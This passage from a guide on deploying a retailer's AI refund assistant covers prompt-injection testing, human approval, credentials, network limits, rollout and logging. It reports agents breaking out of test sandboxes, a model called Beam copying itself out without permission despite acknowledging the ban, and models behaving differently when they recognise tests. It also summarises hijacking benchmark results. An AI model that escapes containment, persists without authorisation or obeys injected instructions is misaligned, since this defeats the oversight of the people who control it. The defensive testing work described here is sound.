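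Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They cite research on mental fatigue, on people ignoring annoying notifications, and on lay users trusting algorithms too much. Meta likewise lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as a way its rule can fail. Neither source reports how often people wrongly approve an agent's actions, so the retailer can't tell from them how much protection a clerk provides.

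ETSI provision 5.1.4-1 only recommends ("should") that designers include and maintain the means for human oversight. But if an organisation counts oversight as a risk control, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it ("shall") to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight reduce the risk, so an untested "approve" button isn't enough.

It is better to ask the clerk less often. Ordinary software could pay small refunds that meet the rules and send the clerk only the 15 or so a week that are large or unusual. The clerk could then spend ten minutes on each and still finish in half the time. Attackers may keep their requests small to avoid the clerk, so the retailer still needs its daily limit on refunds.

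The clerk also needs the right information. Provision 5.1.4-2 recommends making outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but a deceived model can write a convincing explanation of why the refund is due. The approval screen should therefore show facts straight from the order database, such as the price, the delivery date and the customer's earlier refunds, next to the original email. The clerk can't see instructions written in invisible characters, so the software has to remove or reveal them before the email is displayed.

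Provision 5.1.4-4 also recommends that developers verify that the system contains the controls its data custodian specified, such as allowing access to only one customer's records at a time. Provision 5.1.4-5 recommends telling end-users which uses are prohibited. Staff using a system like CaMeL should be told not to paste a customer's email into the instructions box, because the privileged model would treat the customer's words as a trusted request.

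To test how well the clerk catches hostile requests, the retailer can slip ten fake ones into the queue over a few months, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerk stops. If the clerk stops six, the refund limits have to limit the losses from requests like the four that got through. An assessor can also look at the approval log, since a clerk who has approved 400 requests in a row at three seconds each isn't checking them.

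## Testing before release

The fake refund requests in the clerk's queue test only one control, so the retailer should also attack the rest of the assistant before any customer uses it. In the separate-reader design, one model reads the email and ordinary software decides on the refund. If the retailer has chosen this design, it needs to find out whether the refund limits hold, how often hostile text fools the reading model, and what an attacker can get out of the finished system.

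ETSI requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1), and operators to test a system before deploying it, with developers' support (5.2.5-2). Both must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use (5.2.3-3), so the retailer can't rely on the developer's published scores alone. ETSI doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what counts as a pass.

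### Software, model and system tests

Software checks cover the ordinary code. An engineer requests a £51 refund to see whether the £50 limit blocks it, then sends several requests at once to see whether the daily limit counts them all. The engineer also logs in with the assistant's own database account and tries to open another customer's record. Apart from timing faults, code gives the same answer every time, so a pass is strong evidence that the rule holds, though it doesn't show whether an email can fool the model.

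In a model test, the retailer gives the reading model hundreds of hostile emails and counts how often it returns the wrong order or reason. The resulting rate is useful for comparing two models or two system prompts, but it doesn't show how much harm a wrong answer would do. ETSI also recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs let people reconstruct its private training data or give them unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1). If the retailer had trained the model on old emails, it could enter the start of a real complaint and see whether the model completes it.

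For a system test, the retailer sends emails to a complete copy of the assistant. The copy has the same tools and permissions as the live version, but the customers are invented and the payments are fake. Testers examine the payments, replies and records it produces. This test has the best chance of finding a flaw like EchoLeak, where each permission looked reasonable on its own. Someone also has to confirm that the copy can't reach real systems, because Anthropic's models have got into three organisations' systems during testing.

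Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems around them. They distinguish "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the system, and treat both as part of ordinary software testing and evaluation.

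The distinction is sound, but its macro level is very broad. It ranges from asking whether a project needs AI to deleting data when the system is retired, and includes users' behaviour and the organisation's incentives. A small company couldn't fit all of that into a test plan. The retailer covered some of it when it asked whether it needed AI and mapped the threats, so before release it can concentrate on attacking the complete system.

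Testers should record what the model attempted as well as what happened. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection did this with its model Beam, which runs a real vending business in Reflection's New York office. An outside company, Andon Labs, enforces spending caps and requires human approval for bank transfers. Because these controls limit what Beam can do, Reflection also counts the actions Beam tries to take. If the retailer's software blocks a £500 refund, the limit has worked, but something earlier in the system has failed, and the log should show that failure.

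### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer sends 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would get through 300 independent attacks unharmed about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound. When there have been no successes, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation. The bound is not an estimate, and the true rate may be much lower. But if it is 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with a probability of about 63%:

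1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

At 20 hostile emails a month, the retailer would receive 100 in five months. To be similarly confident that there is less than a 5% chance of any of those 100 succeeding, it would need to run nearly 6,000 tests without a successful attack.

Whether 300 test emails are enough therefore depends on the harm. With refunds capped at £50, a 1% success rate costs about £10 a month (20 × 1% × £50). The retailer can accept that loss, but not the same success rate for emails that expose the whole customer database. For that risk, it should rely mainly on the software check that the assistant's account opens only one customer's records, because it could hardly send enough test emails to rule out a rare success.

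A score of zero can also mean that the test didn't work. One of Reflection's tests gave a model the chance to copy itself outside the company before a shutdown. Several comparison models scored zero, but they did not detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so their reasoning never reached the option of copying themselves. In the retailer's case, a spam filter might delete the hostile emails before the model reads them. The retailer can check by sending the same emails to a copy with the protections switched off. If none succeeds there either, the score of zero is poor evidence that the protections work.

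Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Reflection measured how often Beam mentioned being tested, both in safety tests and on prompts from ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). However, Reflection cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The retailer's test emails should therefore look like real ones, with believable names and order histories.

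### Why attackers who adapt change the numbers

The calculations above assume that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, but real attackers learn. A fraudster whose email fails can change the wording, try a different excuse or find out which model the retailer uses. Once an email works, the fraudster can send it again, and its chance of success may then be far above 1%.

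The tests may not be independent either. If the retailer's 300 emails all reword one trick, they provide little more evidence than a handful would, and a new trick could succeed well over 1% of the time.

The formula can also overestimate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The gap is probably because some attacks were much harder to carry out than others, so the easy ones succeeded early and the hard ones kept failing. It is better to measure the success rate over repeated attempts than to calculate it from a single-attempt score.

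### The 2025 agent-hijacking tests and what followed

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much adaptation can matter. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich in which an agent does routine office tasks with simulated tools and comes across hostile instructions in the data.

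The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the benchmark's tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system.

CAISI also looked at five harmful actions separately. Their average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25, but the rates varied widely between actions. Getting the agent to run a malicious program often worked and would be very serious. Stealing and deleting the user's files worked less often but could do just as much damage. One overall score would therefore be a poor basis for judging either risk before release.

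These figures are out of date, because the model is two years old and developers have since trained newer ones to resist such attacks, but the general lesson still holds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

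*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, programming or a computer screen. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

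These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately and revise it before submitting it for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The second figure is closer to the success rate of an attack that someone has had time to refine.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in another. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a fraudster would have to guess. But participants had only one turn to fool the agent, while a fraudster can build up a story over several emails.

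Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, are among the paper's co-authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which reduces one source of bias.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The retailer should therefore look for testers who have attacks that recently worked on a strong model, since testing with old attacks on weak models may make its system look more secure than it is.

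### What the newest system cards report

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark and show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
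|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in their multi-agent systems, none of 949 attacks succeeded. Gray Swan's result for the model differs, but the two can both be right because the tests used different attacks and tasks, and Gray Swan allowed repeated attempts.

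The table also comes from a company whose own models top it. Gray Swan's involvement makes the ranking more credible, but the retailer should still test the models on its own emails.

Anthropic also published a result for Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. This is closer to a system test, but the retailer's assistant has different tools and permissions from the system Anthropic tested.

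Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. However, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, in tests without the extra safeguards that customers get. Resisting instructions hidden in an email is different from refusing a user who openly asks for something harmful, and a buyer may need a model that does both.

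The newest results, from October, are for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in programming and computer-use tests. Anthropic published those results with and without probes, extra detectors for prompt injection. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. The retailer's reading model handles only text, so this weakness might not affect it.

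In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published more prompt injection results than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic reported tests for four kinds of use, with results for repeated attempts in some of them. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. Buyers have more to find out when a developer doesn't publish figures, though the model isn't necessarily weak.

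### Deciding whether to release

The retailer should write down what would stop the release before it sees any results. Otherwise, once the launch date is close, somebody will argue that four successful attacks are nearly as good as three. Its criteria might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| What the retailer tests | What stops the release |
|---|---|
| Refund limits | Any payment above the limit per refund or per day |
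| Access to customer records | Any record that doesn't belong to the sender |
| 300 hostile emails to the complete system | More than three refunds that aren't due |
| 200 genuine emails from last year | More than 20 wrong outcomes |

The last row is needed because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass the other three tests. The threshold of three successful attacks is based on the money at stake. Three successes in 300 independent tests give an upper bound of about 2.6% on the attack success rate. At that rate, 20 hostile emails a month would cause an expected monthly loss of about £26. Attackers who adapt could succeed more often, so the daily limit is still needed to cap the total loss.

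Criteria without numbers leave more room for argument. Under Reflection's safety framework, a model copying itself out without permission is one of the behaviours that could make its loss-of-control risk "Critical". In about 30% of the audits for unauthorised persistence, Beam attempted or carried out a clear violation. All the violations came from one scenario, in which it copied itself to an outside workspace to finish a job, usually after acknowledging that this wasn't allowed. Reflection still rated the risk "Limited" because it found no material loss of people's ability to monitor, evaluate and control the model. That judgement may be reasonable, but outsiders could check it more easily if Reflection had set a maximum rate beforehand.

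Reflection also compares Beam's risk of helping someone make biological or chemical weapons with that of similar models already available. This comparison makes sense for a developer deciding whether a release would add to the danger in the world. It would be a bad criterion for the retailer, which would lose just as much when its assistant was fooled, even if a competitor's assistant were equally easy to fool.

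ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to AI (5.2.5-2.1). The people who built the assistant tend to test it against attacks they designed it to resist. CREST, a body that accredits security-testing companies, has a 2026 standard for AI security testers, and the retailer can ask candidates whether they meet it. The retailer should also ask whether they have attacked agents that can use real tools. It should give testers the design documents, the system prompt and enough days to adapt when their first attacks fail, because a qualified tester with one afternoon and a fixed list of attacks would mostly repeat what the retailer could do itself.

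The retailer might also want an assessor to check its testing against ETSI's standard. ETSI says TS 104 216 gives guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions, but it is only an informative reference, so an organisation can conform without using it. Conformity also wouldn't prove that the assistant is hard to attack, because provision 5.2.5-2 requires the retailer to test before deployment but doesn't stop it from deploying an assistant that did badly in the tests.

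Test results also have to reach whoever can act on them. ETSI recommends that developers share their findings with operators (5.2.5-3), and the retailer should ask for these findings in its contract. A useful report states the exact model version, the attacks tried, the number of attempts allowed and which safeguards were on. The retailer should also report successful attacks to the developer, since other customers may have the same weakness. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each finding, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They warn that red teaming without this follow-up is only for show.

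Finally, one named person needs the power to refuse release. ETSI's testing provisions don't require this, but without it a failed test may lead to discussion without stopping the release. The finance director is a reasonable choice because she didn't build the assistant and has already accepted its remaining risks. Her entry might read: "Release refused, 9 June. The assistant paid five refunds that were not due, and our limit was three. Fix the reading step and retest with new attacks as well as these five."

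The new attacks matter because engineers can stop five known emails from working without fixing the underlying weakness. The same criteria can apply again when a major update requires a retest. An assessor can check that the criteria predate the results and ask whether the retailer announced the launch before the finance director made her decision. If it did, she may not have been free to refuse.

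## Putting the system into service

Suppose the assistant passes its retest and the finance director approves release on 1 September. The tests ran on a copy, so somebody still has to create accounts, copy settings and open network connections for the real service. Mistakes in this setup can undo protections built into the design. For example, building the software to open one customer's record at a time gives no protection if it logs in with an account that can open all of them.

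The operator's work around the launch follows this order:

1. Check the threat model's assumptions against the live environment.
2. Give the system its own identity.
3. Issue credentials that expire quickly.
4. Restrict the network destinations it can reach.
5. Limit its rate of work and its spending.
6. Confirm that the stop mechanism works.
7. Begin with a small pilot.
8. Widen access only when the evidence meets a test set in advance.

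ETSI's provision 5.2.2-1 covers part of this in general terms. It requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and identify suitable measures to secure models, data, processing pipelines and APIs (the connections through which other programs use a model). Government agencies published more specific advice on agents this year.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

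| Category | The agencies' scenario | What it could look like at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments | The refund connection uses an administrator's account |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission decisions, so a compromised component can use account functions that should need a fresh check | The software checks its access once each morning instead of for every email |
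| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both | The reading model picks "damaged" whenever a customer sounds upset |
| Structural | Connected agents accept one another's false outputs, and a bad tool spreads harmful instructions among them | One wrong reason produces both a wrong refund and a wrong reply |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, and nobody can tell which caused it | The log shows a refund but not the email or model version behind it |

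The agencies don't estimate how common these problems are, so the categories work better as a checklist than as a ranking.

They then recommend practices for four stages. During design, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity and separate agents by function, much as the separate-reader design does. During development, they should test the agent by attacking it in a sandbox (a contained environment that controls what a program can reach), restrict it to approved tools and versions, and be able to return to a version known to work. During deployment, operators should threat-model the agent in its new setting, increase its access in phases and prevent it from writing to its own logs. The agent should stop and ask a person when the situation is uncertain. Once the agent is running, operators should monitor its internal steps as well as its outputs, and require a person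 to approve high-impact actions.

An operator preparing a launch needs all four parts of the guidance, because the advice on identity is under design and the advice on just-in-time credentials is under operation. One of the agencies' weaker recommendations is to use a second agent to check new tasks against policy. Text that fools one model may fool another, so a limit in ordinary code is better where the retailer can write one.

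The agencies advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. For the retailer, this could mean holding some refunds overnight, because staff can cancel a pending refund more easily than they can recover the money from the recipient.

The agencies say elsewhere that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the retailer's original assistant, which could open customers' records and move money. The separate-reader version is easier to defend because its models can't choose which records to open. The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. The retailer can record its reasons under those headings.

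### The NCSC's advice in May and August

The NCSC summarised the joint guidance on 15 May in *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026). In the text carried by New Business, the NCSC says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Understanding them is a demanding requirement, since the NCSC also calls advanced models notoriously difficult to interpret in the same text. The retailer can realistically know what the assistant did and which rule allowed it, but not why the model chose a particular word.

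The NCSC also wants organisations to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. They should do this before connecting the agent to real systems or data.

CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 cases, across 10 test runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious, an attempted supply-chain attack on an open-source project, failed, and researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August that formal guidance will eventually replace.

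Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. A person may approve each action beforehand (human in the loop), watch and intervene (human on the loop), or leave the agent to run without review (human out of the loop). Organisations should also write down "red lines" that the agent must not cross, and enforce them with more than a prompt, because an agent may interpret instructions in unexpected ways.

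### Checking the live environment

ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the chartered accountants' professional body, advises making the sandbox as similar to the live environment as possible. The two will still differ, so an engineer should repeat a few checks on the live system just before launch:

- Request a £51 refund and confirm that the software refuses it.
- Log in as the assistant and try to open a second customer's record.
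- Try to load a public web page from the assistant's machine.
- Send an attachment and confirm that the software ignores it.
- Compare the live model version and system prompt with those in the test report.

The web-page check guards against the kind of open connection that went unnoticed in Anthropic's tests. The engineer should record the result, the date and their name beside each assumption in the threat model. If a check fails, the retailer has to fix the setting or reassess the risk before launch.

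### Identity and credentials

The NCSC wants every agent to have a unique identity, separate from those of people and other systems. This means giving each agent its own service account, the kind of account programs use to log in, although it is easier to reuse one that already works, such as the website's. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that when something odd happens at 2am, unique identities let staff tell which agent did it and switch off only that one.

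Credentials are the passwords, keys and login sessions that prove an identity. A thief can use a stolen permanent key until somebody notices the theft, so the NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. For example, when Ms Shah's email arrives, the retailer's software could request access to her orders from a credential service. The service would check the assistant's identity and issue a token that gives access only to her records and expires after five minutes.

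A separate program can add the token to the database request, so that the token never reaches either model and hostile text can't make them reveal it. The NCSC suggests this arrangement, and NVIDIA recommends something similar for coding agents.

Token expiry does little against an attacker who controls the assistant's software, because the software can keep requesting new tokens. It also doesn't help when a deceived model misuses a valid token. In both cases, the damage depends on how much each token gives access to and whether the credential service refuses requests that don't match an email.

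### Network destinations and limits

Heaton describes the four levels of network restriction in the NCSC's advice. An agent at level 1 can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only approved destinations, and at level 3 only the model's own service. Level 4 allows no outside access, so the model has to run inside the sandbox.

The retailer chose a hosted model, which rules out level 4. The part of the software that reads emails needs access only to the model, so it can run at level 3 if another program passes it each email. The rest needs access to the mailbox, the order database, the refund software and the outgoing mail server, which puts it at level 2.

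Heaton argues that hostile text can make an agent with read-only access leak private data by putting it into a web address and visiting it, and that an approved list prevents this. The list does block unapproved websites. But the retailer's mail server has to be on the list, and it will deliver a message to anyone. The retailer therefore still needs the separate-reader design's rule that replies go only to the address on the customer's account.

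The NCSC also wants outside organisations to be able to tell whose agent is contacting them. If the assistant ever connects to the courier's system, its requests should identify the retailer, so the courier knows whom to call.

ETSI's provision 5.2.2-2 requires a developer that offers an API to outsiders to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. These limits mainly protect the developer's system and may be far too high to protect the retailer. The joint guidance also recommends rate limits but doesn't mention a spending cap.

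The retailer receives about 60 suitable emails each working day, so the software could stop after 200 a day and pass the rest to staff. The retailer could also cap its monthly bill for the model at twice the expected amount. An attacker could use up the daily limit by sending junk, so the software should alert someone when it reaches that limit.

### Proving that the stop mechanism works

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may require cutting its network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping the program. At the retailer, disabling the assistant's identity prevents it from getting new tokens, but a token issued a moment earlier could work for another five minutes. The stop procedure should therefore also block the assistant's connections and hold any pending refunds.

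The drill should involve the person who will be on duty, using their normal login. An engineer with administrator access may be able to stop the assistant in ten seconds even if the clerk working on Saturday has no way to stop it. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says that somebody has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". After the clerk stops the assistant, an engineer should send a test email and confirm that nothing happens. Staff also need to practise answering the queue themselves.

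### The retailer's rollout

The joint guidance recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access and when to reduce it. It gives no thresholds, so the retailer has to choose its own. These are invented:

| From | What the assistant may do | Limit | Test before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Propose an outcome for each email while staff answer every customer | No replies or payments | Staff disagree with at most 30 of about 600 proposals |
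| 21 September | Reply to questions about deliveries in office hours | 30 replies a day | No reply contains another customer's details, and the clerk stops the assistant within five minutes in a drill |
| 12 October | Propose refunds for a clerk to approve | One refund request in five; £50 each and £150 a day | The clerk overrules at most six of about 120 proposals, and at most three of 300 new hostile test emails lead to a refund that isn't due |
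| 9 November | Pay small refunds itself in office hours | Same as October | Staff find at most two mistakes in a sample of 100 refunds |
| 11 January | Handle all small refunds in office hours | £50 each and £700 a day | Staff find at most two mistakes in a new sample of 100, and can explain every entry in the access log |
| 8 February | Work nights and weekends | Refunds wait until the next working morning | Review in May |

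Delivery questions come first because a mistake usually leads only to a wrong or confusing reply. The rollout does not expand between 9 November and 11 January, when staff are busy with Christmas orders and the emails are unusual. If any payment exceeds the limit or another customer's details are leaked, the assistant returns to the first row of the table.

The pilot includes hostile test emails because a pilot without incidents is poor evidence of security. If the retailer receives five hostile refund emails a week and the pilot handles one refund request in five, the assistant will receive about four of them in four weeks. Even if half of all such attacks worked, there would be about a 6% chance (0.5^4) that all four failed. The pilot is much better for finding ordinary mistakes, since it includes about 120 refund requests. The test emails should come from customer accounts that the retailer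 controls, so that any refund returns to its own card.

Nights and weekends come last because the NCSC suggests running agents in office hours first, when more people can watch them. With a limit of £700 a day, an attack that started on Friday evening could use four days' allowances and take up to £2,800 by Monday morning. Holding the refunds gives staff a chance to cancel them, but it makes some customers wait over the weekend for their money.

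### Whether the limits remove the benefit

A sceptic could say that an agent limited to fixed destinations, a small budget and office hours is hardly autonomous. The retailer wanted autonomy to shorten a three-day wait, but this rollout takes 22 weeks to reach full service. If staff spend six minutes on each of the 300 weekly emails, they spend 30 hours a week answering them. At £15 an hour, the slow rollout could cost up to £9,900 in staff time over the 22 weeks, though probably less because the assistant does some of the work during that period.

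The sceptic has a reasonable case on refunds. An unnoticed error that paid out the full £700 every day for ten working days would cost £7,000, and most errors would cost much less. A leak of customer records is the better reason for caution because the retailer can't undo it. The retailer could therefore shorten the refund steps if the evidence arrives early, but keep the restrictions on records however well the pilot goes.

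Some limits also interfere with the assistant's work more than others. A separate identity, expiring credentials and a tested stop mechanism take engineers some time to set up but don't prevent the assistant from doing anything useful. An approved list of destinations hardly restricts an assistant that needs only a handful of systems, but it could severely restrict an agent meant to research unfamiliar topics on the open web. It may be better to deny that agent access to private data instead.

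The objection is strongest where delay is dangerous. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who warns that autonomous defence "might struggle to keep up" with AI-enabled attacks. Defenders, unlike attackers, have to worry about breaking the business. The NCSC proposes a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often consist of advising a person. Chismon adds that researchers still need to find ways to prove that actions labelled "low risk" really are. Until they do, defenders who need speed will have to accept some risk that they can't measure well.

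### How deployment undoes a good design

Under pressure to launch, an engineer who can't get the assistant's new account to work may use the website's account instead, intending to change it later. Everything runs normally, but the assistant can now open every customer's record. The database's access log would show the website's account making requests from the assistant's machine. The joint guidance also recommends keeping a register of authorised agents and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running. An assistant that appears in the register but never in the database log is probably using another account.

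A permission left over from testing is harder to notice because nobody did anything wrong when they granted it. Perhaps the testers raised the daily refund limit to £10,000 so that their tests wouldn't stop halfway, and the setting went live with everything else. The £51 check would still pass. Exporting the live permissions and limits and comparing them line by line with the approved list would reveal the problem. Giving every test permission an expiry date would make that comparison less important.

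In December, a manager connects the assistant to the courier's claims service so that it can report lost parcels. The courier's notes now reach a model, although they don't appear in the retailer's threat table. The network log would show the date of the first connection, which the retailer can compare with the date of the security review, if there was one. If access were denied by default, the connection would fail until somebody requested it, and the request would create a record before any harm was done. NVIDIA warns against approving an exception once and then allowing it to run many times. But for a permanent connection, the retailer would do better to review it properly and add it to the approved list than to ask a clerk to approve it 50 times a day.

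Staff may also bypass the approved assistant. BSI's *AI agents an extra pair of hands or just extra bother* describes growing concern about "shadow AI agents", which people deploy without their organisation's oversight. A clerk who finds the new assistant too slow might connect her work mailbox to a service she uses at home, and none of the retailer's limits would apply to it. The retailer could find the connection in the mailbox system's list of authorised outside applications, and might find other services in web logs or expense claims.

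None of these records would show a clerk copying a customer's email into her own phone. In its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's NCSC tells public bodies to make usage policies an immediate priority, including for AI tools that staff already use informally. The retailer could start by asking staff which AI tools they use and promising not to punish honest answers. An assessor could ask a clerk to show how she answered her last difficult email.

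## Monitoring, updating, responding to incidents and retiring the system

A clerk can usually explain how she answered a difficult email, but when the assistant answers one, staff have to work out what happened from records. They can do that only if someone decided before launch which records to keep.

### What to log and where to keep it

ETSI's provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can show compliance, investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. It doesn't list what an entry should contain. For one refund, the retailer's records might look like this:

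| Record | Example | What staff can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Email 20817, its sender and its text | What the model read |
| Output | "Order 4417, damaged" | What the model made of it |
| Tool call | Refund of £38 requested at 10:42:07 and paid at 10:42:09 | What the assistant did |
| Permission used | Token for this customer's records; refund rule 3 | Why the software allowed it |
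| Versions | Model version, system prompt 12, refund rules 7 | Which other emails the same fault may have affected |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends that the software enforcing the rules, not the model, make and record each decision to allow an action. The records should also cover refused requests.

Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings. This applies to the retailer too, because it wrote its own system prompt. Without the log, staff might see that refunds rose on 3 December but not that a colleague had edited the prompt the day before.

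The assistant must not be able to change any of these records. Ordinary software should write them and send them to a separate account that neither the assistant nor its engineers can edit. The payment provider keeps its own list of refunds, which the retailer can compare with the assistant's log each month. If a refund is missing from the log, the logging has failed or somebody has bypassed it.

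The retailer also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Anthropic started looking in July for incidents that dated back to April, and a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have found little. One benchmark is a US government memorandum from May 2026. It requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*.

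But the logs contain customers' emails, so the longer the retailer keeps them, the more a thief could steal. The retailer could keep tool calls, permissions and versions for a year and delete the text of emails after six months, unless an investigation needs it. It should set these periods before an incident, when nobody has a reason to want a particular record deleted.

*CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants US agencies to plan their logging so that they can use the logs when an attack happens. The retailer can test its own logs by choosing a refund from six weeks ago and giving an engineer who didn't build the assistant an hour to explain it from the logs.

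### Why the assistant's own explanation isn't enough

The assistant will nearly always give a quick answer when asked why it paid the refund, but that answer is a prediction, like any other text a language model writes. If a fraudster claimed by email to have returned the goods, the assistant may give the return as its reason for approving the refund, but only the warehouse's records can show whether the goods came back.

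The explanation can still suggest where to look. The retailer should keep it, along with any reasoning the model wrote before acting, and check each claim in it against a record that the model didn't produce.

Provision 5.4.2-3 recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this would help address security threats. For a language model, this could mean measuring activity inside the network while it runs. The retailer can't do this with a hosted model, so it would have to ask whether the developer does.

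### 119 alerts, 19 of them real

ETSI recommends analysing logs for anomalies and security breaches (5.4.2-2), and most organisations will want software to check the logs first. Suppose the retailer buys a detector that catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Of the next 10,000 emails, 20 are hostile, a lower rate than in the earlier examples.

20 × 95% = 19 real alerts

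9,980 × 1% ≈ 100 false alerts

19 ÷ 119 ≈ 16%

About five alerts in six are false, even though the detector correctly passes 99% of genuine emails. Genuine emails outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1, so the 1% that are wrongly flagged outnumber all the attacks.

Whether this matters depends first on volume. The retailer receives 1,000 emails a week, so 119 alerts in ten weeks is about 12 a week. If each takes a clerk six minutes, that's a little over an hour a week. At the same alert rate, a company with 10,000 emails a day would need nearly 12 hours of clerks' time every day, and its staff would probably start closing alerts unread.

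The retailer should have each alert pass the email to a clerk rather than stop the assistant. A false alarm would then only make a genuine customer wait longer, because a person has to reply. If every alert stopped the assistant, the service would stop about 12 times a week, ten of them because of false alarms.

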